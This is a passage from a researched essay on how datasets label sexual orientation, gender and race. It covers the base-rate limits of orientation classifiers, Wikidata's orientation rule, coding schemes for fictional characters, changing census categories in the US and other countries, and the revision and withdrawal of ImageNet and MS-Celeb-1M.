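Only 35 of the 225 flags are right, or about 16 percent. Most flags would still be wrong with a better classifier. Gelman and colleagues calculate that if 4 percent of people are gay, and a classifier is right about 90 percent of gay people and 90 percent of straight people, 27 percent of its flags would be right. Even a classifier that found every gay person would have to be right about roughly 96 percent of straight people for half its flags to be right.

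A researcher who used the classifier in the table to count gay people in a photo archive would report 22.5 percent instead of the true 5 percent. In principle, the researcher could correct this with the known error rates, by subtracting the 20 percent that would be flagged if nobody were gay and dividing by 0.5, the difference between the two groups' flag rates. That gives (0.225 − 0.20) / 0.5, or 5 percent. But if the specificity in the archive were 78 percent instead of 80, the classifier would flag 24.4 percent of people and the corrected estimate would be 8.8 percent. Error rates measured on dating profiles are unlikely to hold to within two points for wedding photographs or press portraits.

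Kosinski and Wang accept the arithmetic but object that an attacker need not flag everyone above a fixed threshold. In their example, 70 of 1,000 men are gay and the model has five photographs of each man. It ranks the men by how likely they are to be gay, and 47 of the top 100 are gay, including nine of the top ten. A classifier that is useless for labelling a dataset could still give a hostile government a short list of likely gay men, and the straight men on it would be in danger too. The EU now bans systems that infer sexual orientation from biometric data.

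### Wikidata's rule and what it does to counts

Knowledge bases can record sexual orientation without inferring it from images. Wikidata, a database that volunteers edit, has a field for it. The field's description, as reproduced in CityGraph's *sexual orientation (P91)*, permits an entry only if people "have stated it themselves, unambiguously", or if they have died and historians widely agree on it. Makers of a celebrity image dataset could copy these entries, much as MS-Celeb-1M's makers took facts from Freebase.

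The rule protects living people from rumour, but editors disagree about what counts as evidence. One editor on Wikimedia Phabricator, where volunteers coordinate technical work, objected to a proposal that would not treat a same-gender marriage as sufficient evidence that a person isn't heterosexual. Such a marriage is much stronger evidence than facial appearance, but it doesn't show whether someone is gay or bisexual, and it isn't a statement of identity.

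Sexual orientation labels can also be deleted in bulk. Wikidata's *WikiProject LGBT* dates a mass removal of orientation statements to May 2020, and editors mention a similar one in 2016. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Unsourced_sexual_orientation*, volunteers set out to restore statements a bot had deleted and to add sources so that they would not be deleted again. Anyone who compared counts from before and after the deletion would have found fewer people recorded as queer, even though nobody's orientation had changed.

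Blank entries can distort estimates of how many people are queer. CASTAC's *Toward a Linked Data Approach to Shifting Identities and Null Values* (2025) notes that library catalogues, databases and surveys usually treat a missing value as an empty field. In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 actors, 200 are recorded as gay, lesbian or bisexual, 20 as heterosexual, and the rest have no entry. Counting the blanks as heterosexual gives an estimate of 2 percent queer. Dropping them gives 91 percent, because straight people seldom announce their orientation and editors seldom record it. The entries establish only that at least 200 of the actors are queer.

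That minimum is hard to compare across countries or periods. Where coming out is dangerous, fewer people make the statement the rule requires, so a ranking of countries by their number of queer actors would partly reflect how safe it is to come out there. *Remove NA*, FactGrid's queer history project, points out that applications built on Wikidata inherit its gaps. An archive could reduce the confusion by recording "no public statement found" separately from "heterosexual by own account".

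In *The Queer Gap in Cultural Analytics*, Chang (2023) suggests studying queerness as a shared culture, not only as a label on individuals. For example, a scholar might trace how the style of Broadway musicals has changed since the Stonewall riots of 1969. This approach outs nobody, but researchers can't use it to count the gay people in a photo collection. Fictional characters are easier to count because a writer can specify their sexuality in the script.

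### Auditing fairness without the label

Tomasev and colleagues use a model for predicting HIV infections to show what a bias audit can reveal. In validation, the model identified 46.4 percent of future cases among men and none among women. Researchers could detect this failure because the records included gender. If the model had failed lesbians or gay men in the same way, researchers could not have detected it from records that omitted sexual orientation.

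Asking people to volunteer their sexual orientation helps only partly. Those who answer may be a small and unusually open fraction of the community, so an error rate calculated from them may not apply to the rest. Guessing sexual orientation from other data risks outing people and can turn stereotypes into the definition of the group.

Some methods therefore try to protect groups that nobody has identified. One of them, distributionally robust optimisation, trains a model to do as well as possible for whichever sufficiently large group it serves worst. A system that makes 20 errors among 1,000 people has an error rate of 2 percent, but if all 20 errors fall on the same 50 people, that group's error rate is 40 percent. Training against this worst case limits the harm to any sufficiently large group, whether its members share an orientation, a religion or a disability. But an auditor still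 can't tell whether the system is failing gay people in particular, and a group smaller than the minimum size chosen in advance may get no protection.

Another approach, individual fairness, requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Someone must define "similar" without knowing anyone's orientation. If a hiring system treats volunteering for a gay charity as a relevant difference between two applicants, it can meet this requirement and still discriminate.

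Auditors can sometimes test how software treats published material, without labelling individual people. Tomasev and colleagues describe a study of software that scores online posts for toxicity. The software routinely rated drag queens' posts as offensive as those of white supremacists. Because the drag queens were already public performers, the researchers could find the bias without inferring anyone's private orientation. An image auditor could likewise check how captioning software describes published photographs of Pride marches or same-sex weddings, though this would not show how the software treats gay people in ordinary portraits.

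## Coding the identities of characters in films, games and artworks

Labelling a fictional character does not expose anyone's private life, but the character cannot report their own identity. If a film never indicates whether its detective is gay, usually nobody can settle the question. Researchers who count characters therefore use portrayed labels, which they often collect through content analysis. In this method, trained coders follow written rules to record what appears in a sample of films, games or other works. The rules set out what counts as a character, which labels are available and what to do when a work is unclear. Coders can draw on a character's name, voice and story, so they usually have more evidence than an annotator with a single photograph.

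### A census of video game characters

*The virtual census* (Williams, Martins and colleagues, 2009) compared the people in video games with the population of the United States. The researchers took the 150 top-selling games on nine systems over a year from March 2005. Because some titles appeared on more than one system, this came to 133 games, which made up over 95 percent of sales. An expert player recorded half an hour of each game, and two research assistants with ten hours of training coded every character's gender, race and age. The assistants found 8,572 characters, and the researchers kept the 4,966 who were human. Agreement between the assistants (κ) was 0.93 for gender and 0.89 for race.

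The researchers weighted each game by the number of copies it sold, so that their results would reflect what people played. With this weighting, 85.2 percent of the characters were male, compared with 81.2 percent without it, because games that sold more copies tended to have a larger share of male characters. The researchers also compared the weighted results for race with figures from the 2000 census.

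| Label | Game characters (%) | US population (%) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 80.05 | 75.1 |
| Black | 10.74 | 12.3 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 5.03 | 4.0 |
| Hispanic | 2.71 | 12.5 |
| Biracial | 1.39 | 2.4 |
| Native American | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The two columns are not quite comparable. Each character received only one label, so the character percentages add up to 100. The population percentages add up to 107 because the census records Hispanic origin separately from race, and most Hispanic people also appear under a race. The population figure for "White" thus includes many Hispanic people, and the comparison probably understates how over-represented non-Hispanic white people were in games.

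Black characters made up 10.74 percent of the overall total, close to the census figure, but this share combines likenesses of real people with characters that game designers invented. In games rated suitable for everyone, 32.6 percent of characters were Black, largely because popular sports games reproduced real athletes. The share was much lower outside sports games, where many of the Black characters were gangsters or street people.

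No player-controlled character in any of the games was Hispanic. The study's significance tests imply that the games had only about 100 player-controlled characters. If each had a 12.5 percent chance of being Hispanic, matching the Hispanic share of the population, at least one would almost certainly have been Hispanic. But if the chance was 2.7 percent, the Hispanic share of all characters, there would be none about 7 percent of the time. The absence is therefore strong evidence that games under-represented Hispanic people, but weaker evidence that designers reserved the leading roles for others.

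*The Virtual Census 2.0* (Harrisson, Marchessault and colleagues, 2020) applied similar categories to the 100 best-selling boxed games in the United Kingdom in 2017. It reported that the female share had risen from 13 percent in 2005 to 22 percent. Williams and colleagues had originally published figures for 2005 of 14.8 percent with weighting and 18.8 percent without it, so the rise could be from three to nine percentage points, depending on the baseline.

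### The Bergen category scheme

*Representations of machine vision technologies in artworks, games and narratives* (Rettberg, Kronman and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of 500 works that use or depict technologies such as facial recognition, drones and deepfakes: 77 games, 190 artworks and 233 films, novels and other narratives. A team led from the University of Bergen in Norway built the dataset without any one country's census categories. The team coded the 778 characters who interact with these technologies, using the following labels.

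| Field | Labels |
|---|---|
| Gender | Female, Male, Non-binary or Other, Trans Woman, Unknown |
| Race or ethnicity | Asian, Black, White, Person of colour, Immigrant, Indigenous, Complex, Unknown |
| Sexuality | Homosexual, Heterosexual, Bi-sexual, Other, Unknown |

The works come from 59 countries, and people in different cultures read race and ethnicity differently, so Rettberg and colleagues concluded that a national list like the one in the virtual census would not work. They treat the labels as social categories whose meanings can overlap, and they included several for different ways of presenting someone as ethnically "other". For example, a Polish cleaner in a Norwegian film might look like everyone else and still be an outsider. A coder can record that with "Immigrant", but would enter "White" if using the virtual census's list. "Person of colour" and "Complex" presumably cover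 characters whom a work presents as non-white without being more specific, or whose background does not fit one label.

However, several labels may fit the same character. A Nigerian immigrant could be "Black", "Immigrant" or "Person of colour", but the field holds only one value, so the number of characters recorded as Black depends partly on which aspect the coder considered most important. Researchers also can't compare their counts with census figures, as Williams and colleagues could, because no census uses this list. The scheme also reflects a national viewpoint. "Person of colour" makes sense in a country with a white majority, but is an odd description of a Japanese character in a film set in Japan.

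The Bergen scheme's sexuality list leaves out some identities, including asexuality. A Temple University project on asexual characters in film and television includes Todd Chavez from the cartoon *BoJack Horseman*, who would come under "Other" in the Bergen scheme. The project collects both explicit and implicit examples. When a work gave no explicit information, the Bergen coders relied on "discursive and cultural markers" if they could, but their character file does not distinguish the labels they inferred this way from those that characters state explicitly.

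The coders first coded many of the works as a group. Once they agreed on most labels, they worked individually and met again when someone had low confidence in a label. Rettberg and colleagues do not report κ, so readers cannot compare the coders' consistency with that of the virtual census. A confident but mistaken coder might not have raised a label for discussion, although the core team checked all the entries made by student assistants.

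The dataset also does not show how common different kinds of character are in culture generally. The team looked for a wide range of works, included at most three by each artist, and stopped collecting examples of a technology once they had enough variety. That suits a study of how artists imagine facial recognition, but the percentage of women in the dataset depends heavily on which works the team chose to include.

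### Coding a group from *The Hunger Games*

The coding rules can remove information even when a work is clear. For example, Rettberg and colleagues recorded the Gamemasters in *The Hunger Games*, the officials who run a televised fight to the death, as one character. The table follows their description, and its last row comes from their general rule for customisable characters.

| Field | What the coder knows | Value |
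|---|---|---|
| Species | All are human | Human |
| Gender | The group includes men and women | Unknown |
| Race or ethnicity | The three most prominent are white; Lucia, a minor figure, is Black | Unknown |
| Age | All are adults | Adult |
| Sexuality | The work does not make everyone's explicit | Unknown |
| Group | Several people act together | True |
| Customisable | Only player characters in video games qualify | False |

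Ninety of the 778 entries are groups. A group keeps a label that all its members share, so an all-male group counts as one "Male" character, however many men are in it. The film shows women, men, Black characters and white characters among the Gamemasters, so the group adds nothing to the counts for any of these labels.

In this dataset, "unknown" can mean that the work does not reveal a trait, that the members of a group differ, or that the trait does not apply, as with the sexuality of a surveillance drone. A researcher can use the group field to find some of the groups whose members differ, but the file does not distinguish traits that are not revealed from traits that do not apply.

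The rule of one value per field also affects three characters whom the works explicitly present as transgender women: Paladin, a robot in Annalee Newitz's novel *Autonomous*; Max Lao in the game *Technobabylon*; and "Chelsea Manning" in Heather Dewey-Hagborg's artwork *Probably Chelsea*. The team could have tagged them as both transgender and women, but chose the single label "Trans Woman", so a search for "Female" does not return them. The scheme has no label for trans men, and the team found no explicitly trans male character among those who interact with machine vision in the 500 works.

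The quotation marks around Manning's name indicate a persona, the dataset's term for a work's representation of a real person. The labels describe the persona and may not match the person. If a straight singer plays a gay man in a music video, the coder should enter "Homosexual". Williams and colleagues did not distinguish invented characters from digital versions of athletes.

According to the ethics statement, the team looked for works that reflected the perspectives of LGBTQ+ people and people of colour, but did not record creators' gender or sexuality as it did for characters. This protects the artists' privacy, though users cannot tell from the dataset alone whether, say, women artists portray facial recognition differently. The protection is incomplete because the files include Wikidata identifiers for many creators, which someone could use to look up any information Wikidata holds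 about their gender or sexuality.

### How many women, and how many non-white characters

The three trans women are 0.4 percent of the 778 characters, so including them barely changes the share of women. The treatment of "Unknown" can matter far more. In an invented dataset of 1,000 characters that uses the Bergen scheme's labels, 300 are "Female", 4 "Trans Woman", 480 "Male", 9 "Non-binary or Other" and 207 "Unknown". For race, 400 are "White", 90 "Asian", 80 "Black", 30 "Person of colour", 15 "Indigenous", 15 "Immigrant", 20 "Complex" and 350 "Unknown".

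| Count | Rule | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | "Female" only, out of all characters | 30.0 |
| Women | "Female" and "Trans Woman", out of all characters | 30.4 |
| Women | The same two labels, leaving out "Unknown" | 38.3 |
| Non-white | Asian, Black, Person of colour and Indigenous, out of all characters | 21.5 |
| Non-white | The same, plus Immigrant and Complex | 25.0 |
| Non-white | The same six labels, leaving out "Unknown" | 38.5 |
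| Non-white | Everyone without the label "White" | 60.0 |

The last rule is easy to apply by mistake in code, because a filter for "not White" also returns every character whose race is unknown. Leaving out the unknowns is more defensible, but it inflates the non-white share if authors tend to mention race only when a character is not white. Dropping actors with no recorded orientation similarly inflates the queer share. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the number of unknowns alongside the other counts.

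Deciding whether to count trans women as women means deciding what the category "woman" covers, even when the choice hardly changes the total. rOpenSci, a group that publishes research software, has a tool for recoding survey answers about gender. The tool's shorter list includes trans men under "man", while its longer list keeps more of the original answers. Bergen's separate label for trans women likewise lets a researcher study them or add them to a count of all women, provided the researcher knows that "Female" excludes them.

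Non-human characters also affect the counts. The Database of Machine Vision in Art, Games and Narratives, the team's online version of the data, lists seven characters as "Non-binary or Other". Four are human, one belongs to a fictional species, and two are machines that the team coded as white children. Anyone using the data to study how artists portray nonbinary people would have to decide whether to include the machines. Williams and colleagues avoided this question by dropping all non-human characters, but the same rule would have removed Paladin, one of the three trans women in this database.

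### What the published code merges

The Bergen team also published R code for analysing the dataset. One script by Rettberg, *machinevision_plots_by_year_country.R*, combines world regions that have few works before drawing a chart. It merges the Middle East and North Africa with Sub-Saharan Africa, and South Asia with East Asia and the Pacific. This changes the region a work is counted under but not the gender, race or sexuality recorded for its characters.

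*Scripts for analysing data* (Rettberg, 2022), the guide to the code, describes another script that simplifies character traits "by combining values". An analysis that uses it may therefore have fewer categories than the original file. The guide does not list which values the script combines, so readers need to check the code before comparing the results with their own counts.

The second script also joins the list of characters to the actions they perform. In the joined table, a woman who performs ten actions can appear on ten rows, so counting rows gives the number of actions women perform rather than the number of women. The file of works repeats its entries even more. The film *Minority Report* takes up 442 rows, one for each combination of its characters, technologies and other attributes. Rettberg and colleagues warn that counting without removing duplicates gives "vastly inflated and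 incorrect results".

### Wrong predictions as cases to study

Researchers can also use identity labels to find scenes that deserve a closer look. The Bergen team described characters' actions using verbs that end in "-ing" if the character is active ("scanning") and "-ed" if the character is acted upon ("scanned"). In *Algorithmic failure as a humanities methodology*, Rettberg (2022) trained a classifier to predict whether an action was active or passive from information about the characters alone.

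Rettberg used a nearest-neighbour classifier, one of the simplest kinds, which gives a new case the most common label among the most similar cases in its training data. She wanted to test a proposal by the anthropologist Anders Kristian Munk and colleagues that the cases a classifier gets wrong are often the most rewarding to interpret. In her *Video abstract for "Algorithmic failure as a humanities methodology"*, she explains that the most common uses of machine vision in the dataset were "a bit boring", since people naturally use it to scan and analyse things.

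The actions the classifier predicted correctly were generally unemotional and treated the technology as a simple tool. The actions it got wrong were more ambivalent and emotionally loaded, and involved more complicated power relationships between characters and technologies. Rettberg concluded that the method works beyond anthropology and does not require a complex neural network.

However, a classifier may also make a wrong prediction because labels are missing. If a drone and a mysterious stranger both have "Unknown" for gender, race and sexuality, the classifier has little information to tell them apart. Deciding that a scene is ambivalent also takes judgment, so a stricter test would be to have people rate the actions without knowing which ones the classifier got wrong. These problems are minor for a scholar who only wants a list of scenes to reread, because checking a false lead takes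 little time.

### Kronman and Mandell on classification

Linda Kronman, a media artist who helped build the Bergen dataset, found classifying characters especially difficult. In an essay for 4S, a scholarly society for the social study of science, she describes reducing rich artworks to keywords and calls the many decisions involved "performing bias". She often wished she could leave the job to a machine classifier, but doing it herself helped her see how troubling such classifiers' behaviour was, since their makers face the same decisions. She argues that no dataset can be free of bias, and that researchers need to examine how people make datasets as well as correct bad labels.

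Category schemes may still differ in quality. Because Rettberg and colleagues published their rule for groups, a reader can work out why the women among the Gamemasters are missing from the count and decide whether that matters. Decisions about individual characters are harder to examine because the file does not record which hint led a coder to choose "Asian" or "Heterosexual".

Mandell (2019), in *Gender and Cultural Analytics*, objects to dividing cultural data into "male" and "female" and treating the result as a natural fact. Her examples are studies of novelists' writing. In one, by Matthew Jockers, a program identified an author's gender correctly 80 percent of the time and a novel's genre 67 percent of the time, and Jockers called gender a strong signal. Mandell points out that the program had two genders to choose from but eleven genres. Guessing would be right half the time for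 gender and about 9 percent of the time for genre, so the program was 1.6 times as accurate as guessing for gender and about seven times as accurate for genre.

She also argues that such programs partly detect genre when they seem to detect gender. At her request, Jan Rybicki compared works by Mary Wollstonecraft with works by two men. Wollstonecraft's novels were closest in style to William Godwin's, and her essays were far from her own fiction. With one exception, the main division was between novels and essays, not between the woman and the men. This small test does not account for an accuracy of 80 percent, and Mandell accepts that the program measured something real. She thinks it measured writing conventions that novelists helped create and anyone could imitate.

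Mandell would replace the two labels with more specific ones, such as "women writing as men" or "men writing as men in the voice of a woman". A similar scheme for characters could record separately that Paladin is a robot, a woman and transgender. Finer categories contain fewer cases each, as the seven "Non-binary or Other" characters show, and Mandell expects them to be harder for a program to predict. She quotes the literary scholar Ted Underwood as saying that computers can handle the complexity. A database can store contradictory labels for the same person, link each label to the observer who chose it, and replace a single answer with probabilities.

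## How categories change between countries and over time

The Bergen team avoided national categories because its 500 works came from 59 countries. Makers of face datasets also collect pictures from many countries, but they usually use one country's list of categories. An annotator in Ohio may therefore sort people from Cairo or São Paulo using labels those people have never seen on a form.

### One woman and five censuses

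Suppose a dataset contains a portrait of Nadia, who has light brown skin and curly black hair and was born in Cairo to Egyptian parents. The table shows how she might answer the census in each of five countries.

| Census | Question | Available labels | Nadia's likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2020 | Hispanic origin, then race | White, Black, American Indian or Alaska Native, several Asian and Pacific Islander groups, some other race | Not Hispanic; White |
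| Brazil, 2022 | Colour or race | *Branca* (white), *preta* (black), *parda* (brown or mixed), *amarela* (of East Asian origin), *indígena* | *Parda* or *branca* |
| England and Wales, 2021 | Ethnic group | Nineteen groups under the headings Asian, Black, Mixed, White and Other | Arab, under "Other" |
| India, 2011 | Scheduled Caste or Tribe, religion, mother tongue | No racial categories | Neither caste nor tribe; her religion; Arabic |
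| France | Country of birth, nationality | No racial or ethnic categories | Egypt; Egyptian or French |

In the United States, Nadia would count as "White", since the 2020 census form gave "Egyptian" as an example of what to write under that heading. Brazil's labels depend more on colour than on descent, so if Nadia had a brother with lighter skin, he might choose a different label from hers. England and Wales have a specific label for her, but a statistician who reports only the five main headings would put her in "Other".

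India's census has no racial categories. It records whether people belong to the Scheduled Castes or Scheduled Tribes, officially listed groups that qualify for reserved places in education and public employment. The next census, due in 2027, is to record everyone's caste for the first time since 1931. Annotators can't tell a person's caste from their face, and FairFace's label "Indian" has no equivalent on the Indian census form.

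French law forbids organisations from processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, with some exceptions. In 2007 the Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity may use objective facts such as birthplace, but may not be based on ethnic origin or race. An auditor checking whether a collection of French faces matches the population therefore has no official racial breakdown to compare it with.

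The same word can cover different people in different countries or at different times. The 2001 census of England and Wales listed Chinese people outside the "Asian" heading, but the 2011 census listed them under it. Chinese people would therefore be labelled "Asian" in a British dataset based on the 2011 categories but not in one based on the 2001 categories.

Governments have also changed individual people's labels. *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen's 2019 essay on image datasets, describes how officials in apartheid South Africa classified people by "appearance and general acceptance or repute". The officials reclassified many of them, some more than once.

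### The US race standard from 1977 to 2024

Many datasets borrow from the US government's list of racial and ethnic categories. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office, sets this list, which is the minimum that federal agencies use. It issued the first standard in 1977, largely because agencies had new duties to enforce civil rights laws, and revised it in 1997 and 2024.

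| Person | 1977 standard | 1997 standard | 2024 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | White | White | Middle Eastern or North African |
| A Samoan man | Asian or Pacific Islander | Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander | Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander |
| A woman with one Black and one white parent | The single category that best matched how her community saw her | Black, White or both | Black, White or both |
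| A Mexican American who identifies with no other group | Hispanic, with or without a race, depending on the form | Hispanic, plus an answer to a separate race question | Hispanic or Latino |

The 2024 standard merges the questions on race and Hispanic origin into one question with seven categories (OMB, 2024). People can choose as many categories as they like, and a single choice counts as a complete answer. The old pair of questions had worked badly for Hispanic people. In the 2020 census, 43.5 percent of them, more than 23 million people, either reported no race or were classified only as "Some Other Race". The 1997 standard did not include that category, and the census offered it only because a separate law required it. A dataset maker who copied the 1997 race list would therefore have had no suitable label for many Hispanic people.

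OMB relied heavily on a 2015 Census Bureau test that covered 1.2 million homes. Only some versions of the form had a Middle Eastern or North African box. Members of the public had asked OMB to count Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese people in the new category, but most people in those groups did not choose it.

| Respondents | Chose White or Black when the form had no new box | Chose White or Black when it did | Chose the new box |
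|---|---|---|---|
| Armenian | White, 90.8% | White, 79.0% | 12.6% |
| Somali | Black, 96.2% | Black, 94.2% | 0.0% |
| Sudanese | Black, 98.4% | Black, 87.2% | 8.0% |

Small changes in wording also affected the answers. OMB's advisers wanted the form to include the sentence "Note, you may report more than one group", to encourage people to choose several. When researchers tested it, considerably fewer people did so, and OMB left it out. In interviews with Afro-Latino people, all the participants had chosen both "Hispanic or Latino" and "Black or African American" when they signed up, but about half chose only "Hispanic or Latino" when an interviewer showed them the combined question. The larger 2015 test found no significant difference in the estimated number of Afro-Latinos between the two formats, so the interviews are better evidence that individuals' answers can shift than that the total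 changes.

The new category's boundaries are also uncertain. OMB lists Iranians as an example of Middle Eastern people, and Pakistanis and Afghans as examples of Asian people. The Balochi, the group on which Khan and Fu's four classifiers agreed least, live in all three countries, so these examples suggest one category for a Balochi family in Iran and another for their relatives in Pakistan. The estimates for 2024 in *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian, 2026) range from 3.1 to 5.2 million people, depending on how the count uses ancestry, race and language.

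### The standard's status in late 2026

The 2024 standard remains in force, but agencies have more time to adopt it and may never use parts of it. In September 2025, OMB (2025) postponed two deadlines but confirmed that the standard's provisions "continue to be in effect". Three months later, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2025), Mark Calabria, the official in charge of the review, confirmed that the administration was considering not using the new categories. OMB (2026) then gave the main agencies until March 28, 2027 to submit their plans. DCI Consulting's *Deadline for Federal Agencies to Adopt Changes to Race Categories Extended* reports that the deadline for changing existing forms is now September 28, 2029.

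In November 2024 the Census Bureau (2024) was preparing to use the combined question in the 2030 census and in its large yearly household survey. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* reported in 2026 that the bureau had dropped this plan. In September 2026 the bureau proposed to stop asking about race in the census at all. The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) argues that "immaterial personal characteristics, such as race" should not distort a count whose purpose is to divide seats in Congress among the states.

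*Millions wouldn't be counted and race & ethnicity data wouldn't be gathered* (Schneider, 2026) notes that the census has asked about race since 1790 and that a new administration could revoke the rule after January 2029. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November, when former officials Graves and Santos urged the bureau to abandon it (*New U.S. census rule could damage electoral democracy*, 2026). They argued that without data on race, civil rights lawyers cannot prove that a voting district weakens Black or Latino voting power.

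If the rule takes effect, the 2020 census will remain the latest full count of Americans by race. Researchers who compare the people in films, games or image datasets with the population would then have to use its ageing figures or sample surveys, which are less precise for small groups.

### Official sex and gender categories since January 2025

The federal government changed its categories for sex and gender more abruptly. Executive Order 14168, which President Trump signed on January 20, 2025, defines sex as an "immutable biological classification as either male or female". It classifies people by whether they belong, at conception, to the sex that produces the large or the small reproductive cell. It also tells agencies to offer only "male" and "female" on forms that ask for sex, and not to ask about gender identity.

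This differs from the National Academies' definition of sex as a cluster of traits, but it is no easier for an annotator to apply, because a photograph does not show a person's reproductive cells or anything about their conception.

The change matters more for datasets that take their labels from official records. From April 2022, Americans could choose "X" instead of "M" or "F" on a passport. The State Department stopped offering that choice after the order, and in November 2025 the Supreme Court let the new policy apply while a legal challenge continued. A nonbinary person could therefore have the label "X" in a record from 2023 and "F" in one from 2026, without any change in identity or appearance. Records also differ between countries. India's 2011 census, for example, had a third option for sex, "other".

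### Why dataset labels stay the same

A government that changes its categories can ask people the new question at the next census. Dataset makers can rarely do the same, because they usually pay annotators once before publishing the files and have no way to reach strangers whose pictures they took from Flickr. They could hire annotators to label the images again, but this would produce new observed labels rather than current answers from the people pictured.

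Labels in an image dataset can be old by the time someone uses them. ImageNet takes its vocabulary from WordNet, which researchers at Princeton began in the 1980s. Dulhanty (2020), in *Issues in Computer Vision Data Collection*, describes how about 49,000 online workers in 167 countries applied that vocabulary to 14 million images between 2007 and 2010. People were still training models on the dataset a decade later. Dulhanty argues that repeated use makes a dataset look like a neutral scientific object, because users stop questioning the decisions behind it.

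Researchers also build new datasets from old ones. *The 28 Computer Vision Datasets Used in Algorithmic Fairness Research* (LaChance and Fabris, 2022) summarises a survey of datasets that fairness researchers used between 2014 and 2021, several of which share pictures. Many of the faces in UTKFace, for example, came from MORPH and another collection, and its creators estimated race with an algorithm and had people check the results. The same photograph can therefore have one race label in MORPH and a separate one in UTKFace, whose only options are White, Black, Asian, Indian and "Others". Datasets from the same period already differ in whom they assign to each race, and reusing older pictures adds differences between periods.

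Categories are easier to update in a library catalogue than in a dataset people have already downloaded. Crawford and Paglen recall that the Library of Congress once shelved books on gay and lesbian subjects under "Abnormal Sexual Relations, Including Sexual Crimes", and changed the heading in 1972 after a campaign by librarians. Other libraries could follow the change because they kept using the central scheme. Someone who downloaded ImageNet in 2012 has no ongoing connection to its makers and may never learn that they changed it.

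### ImageNet's person categories

Crawford and Paglen found 2,833 categories under "person" in ImageNet. Some were jobs or hobbies, and others were racial or national groups, including "Black", "Eurasian", "Lapp" and "Yemeni". Many were insults or judgments of character. ImageNet labelled a child in sunglasses a "failure" and a woman asleep on a plane a "snob". It also had separate categories for assistant and associate professors, although a person's face doesn't show their academic rank.

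ImageNet Roulette, part of Crawford and Paglen's project, was an online model trained only on the person categories to show what a model would learn from these labels. Visitors could upload a photograph and see which label the model gave them. This demonstration did not measure how existing products behaved. Most developers used the 1,000-category subset from ImageNet's yearly competition, which has only three categories that describe people: scuba diver, baseball player and bridegroom.

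ImageNet's makers had begun to act before the essay appeared in September 2019. Crawford and Paglen report that about 1.2 million pictures of people had disappeared from the website that January. Yang, Qinami and colleagues, including two of ImageNet's creators, explained their revision in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2020). They applied two tests to 2,832 person categories.

Annotators first marked a label as unsafe if it was offensive in itself, such as a slur, or could be offensive in some contexts, such as a term for sexual orientation. They marked 1,593 categories, or 56 percent, as unsafe, and the team removed these along with about 600,000 images. For the other 1,239, online workers rated from 1 to 5 how easily each word called up a mental picture. This test was meant to identify labels like "assistant professor", which are inoffensive but can't be confirmed from a photograph. Only 158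 scored 4 or more.

The two tests therefore left fewer than 6 percent of the original categories. They are good at finding words that should not be attached to strangers' faces, but they are applied only to the words, not to the pictures. People may find a word easy to picture because they share a stereotype of it, and an inoffensive label can still be wrong for the person in the photograph. Crawford and Paglen argue that deleting offensive terms does not easily solve the problem, because somebody still decides what the remaining images mean.

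### Google and Microsoft drop gender labels

Companies that sell image recognition can change their labels for every customer at once. In February 2020, Google told developers that its Cloud Vision service would tag people as "person" instead of "man" or "woman", because appearance does not reveal a person's gender. Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would retire the features of its face service that inferred gender, age and emotional state, though existing customers could use them for another year. Amazon's and Clarifai's services still returned gender labels when Rondina and colleagues tested them for their 2025 paper.

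These decisions stopped two large suppliers from misgendering people in new pictures, but did not change the labels that customers had already saved. They can also create false trends. Suppose a historian used Google's service in 2019 to tag a newspaper's photographs up to that year, then tagged each later year's photographs as they appeared. In the combined file, the labels for women and men would both fall to zero in 2020, which the historian could easily spot. If a supplier instead retrained its classifier, the share of women could shift by a few percentage points, and nobody would notice unless the file recorded which version had produced each tag.

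### MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal

Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M in June 2019, after a *Financial Times* investigation. According to Crawford and Paglen, the dataset held about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people, including film stars, journalists, activists and known critics of facial surveillance. A Microsoft spokesperson said it was withdrawn because "the research challenge is over".

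By then other researchers had copied the pictures into new datasets. LaChance and Fabris name two, RFW and BUPT, whose makers used Face++ to sort MS-Celeb-1M faces into four racial groups. They note that researchers continue to use withdrawn datasets and their derivatives. Khan and Fu's comparison of racial labels, for example, included RFW and appeared two years after the withdrawal. For *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited MS-Celeb-1M or either of two other collections of people's images, and found the same pattern.

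Removing the original dataset can make the copies harder to interpret. Someone who doubts an RFW label can no longer check on Microsoft's site where the photograph came from, and Face++ may classify it differently now than it did when RFW was made. If a person persuades one dataset's owner to delete her picture, it remains in every copy the owner doesn't control. Lawsuits have forced some companies to respond, but a court order against one company doesn't erase copies held by others.

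### What a label needs to stay interpretable

The US standard is a useful model for documentation. OMB distinguishes four ways to obtain someone's race: asking the person, asking someone who knows them, matching existing records, and having an observer judge. Agencies that publish statistical surveys must record which method they used and how they filled in missing answers, and make this information available to users. When they combine small groups, they should name the groups instead of calling them "other".

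An image dataset would need a few more details. The table shows what its makers might record for Nadia's portrait.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Label and method | "White"; three observers judged a cropped photograph |
| Dates | Photograph 2011; label 2014 |
| Places | Photograph taken in Cairo; observers in the United States |
| Question and options | "Which race best describes this person?"; White, Black, Asian, Hispanic or Other; one answer only |
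| Version | Release 1.2, using categories adapted from the 1997 US standard |
| Mapping to the 2024 standard | "White" or "Middle Eastern or North African"; the label alone cannot settle which |

Without these entries, a user in 2026 would see only the word "White" and might conclude that Nadia looks European. The question and options show that the observers had no Middle Eastern label to choose. The places matter because observers in Cairo might have sorted the same faces into different categories.

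The mapping is the hardest entry to complete. The Samoan man's label is simple to update if the old file has a separate Pacific Islander category, because only the name has changed. But Nadia's old category has split, and the word "White" doesn't show which part she belongs in. If she had given a more detailed answer, such as "Egyptian", a later user could move her to the new category without asking her again. The Census Bureau maintains a code list that links each detailed answer to a broader category. Annotators who see only a face can't supply that detail, so observed labels are harder to update than self-reported ones.

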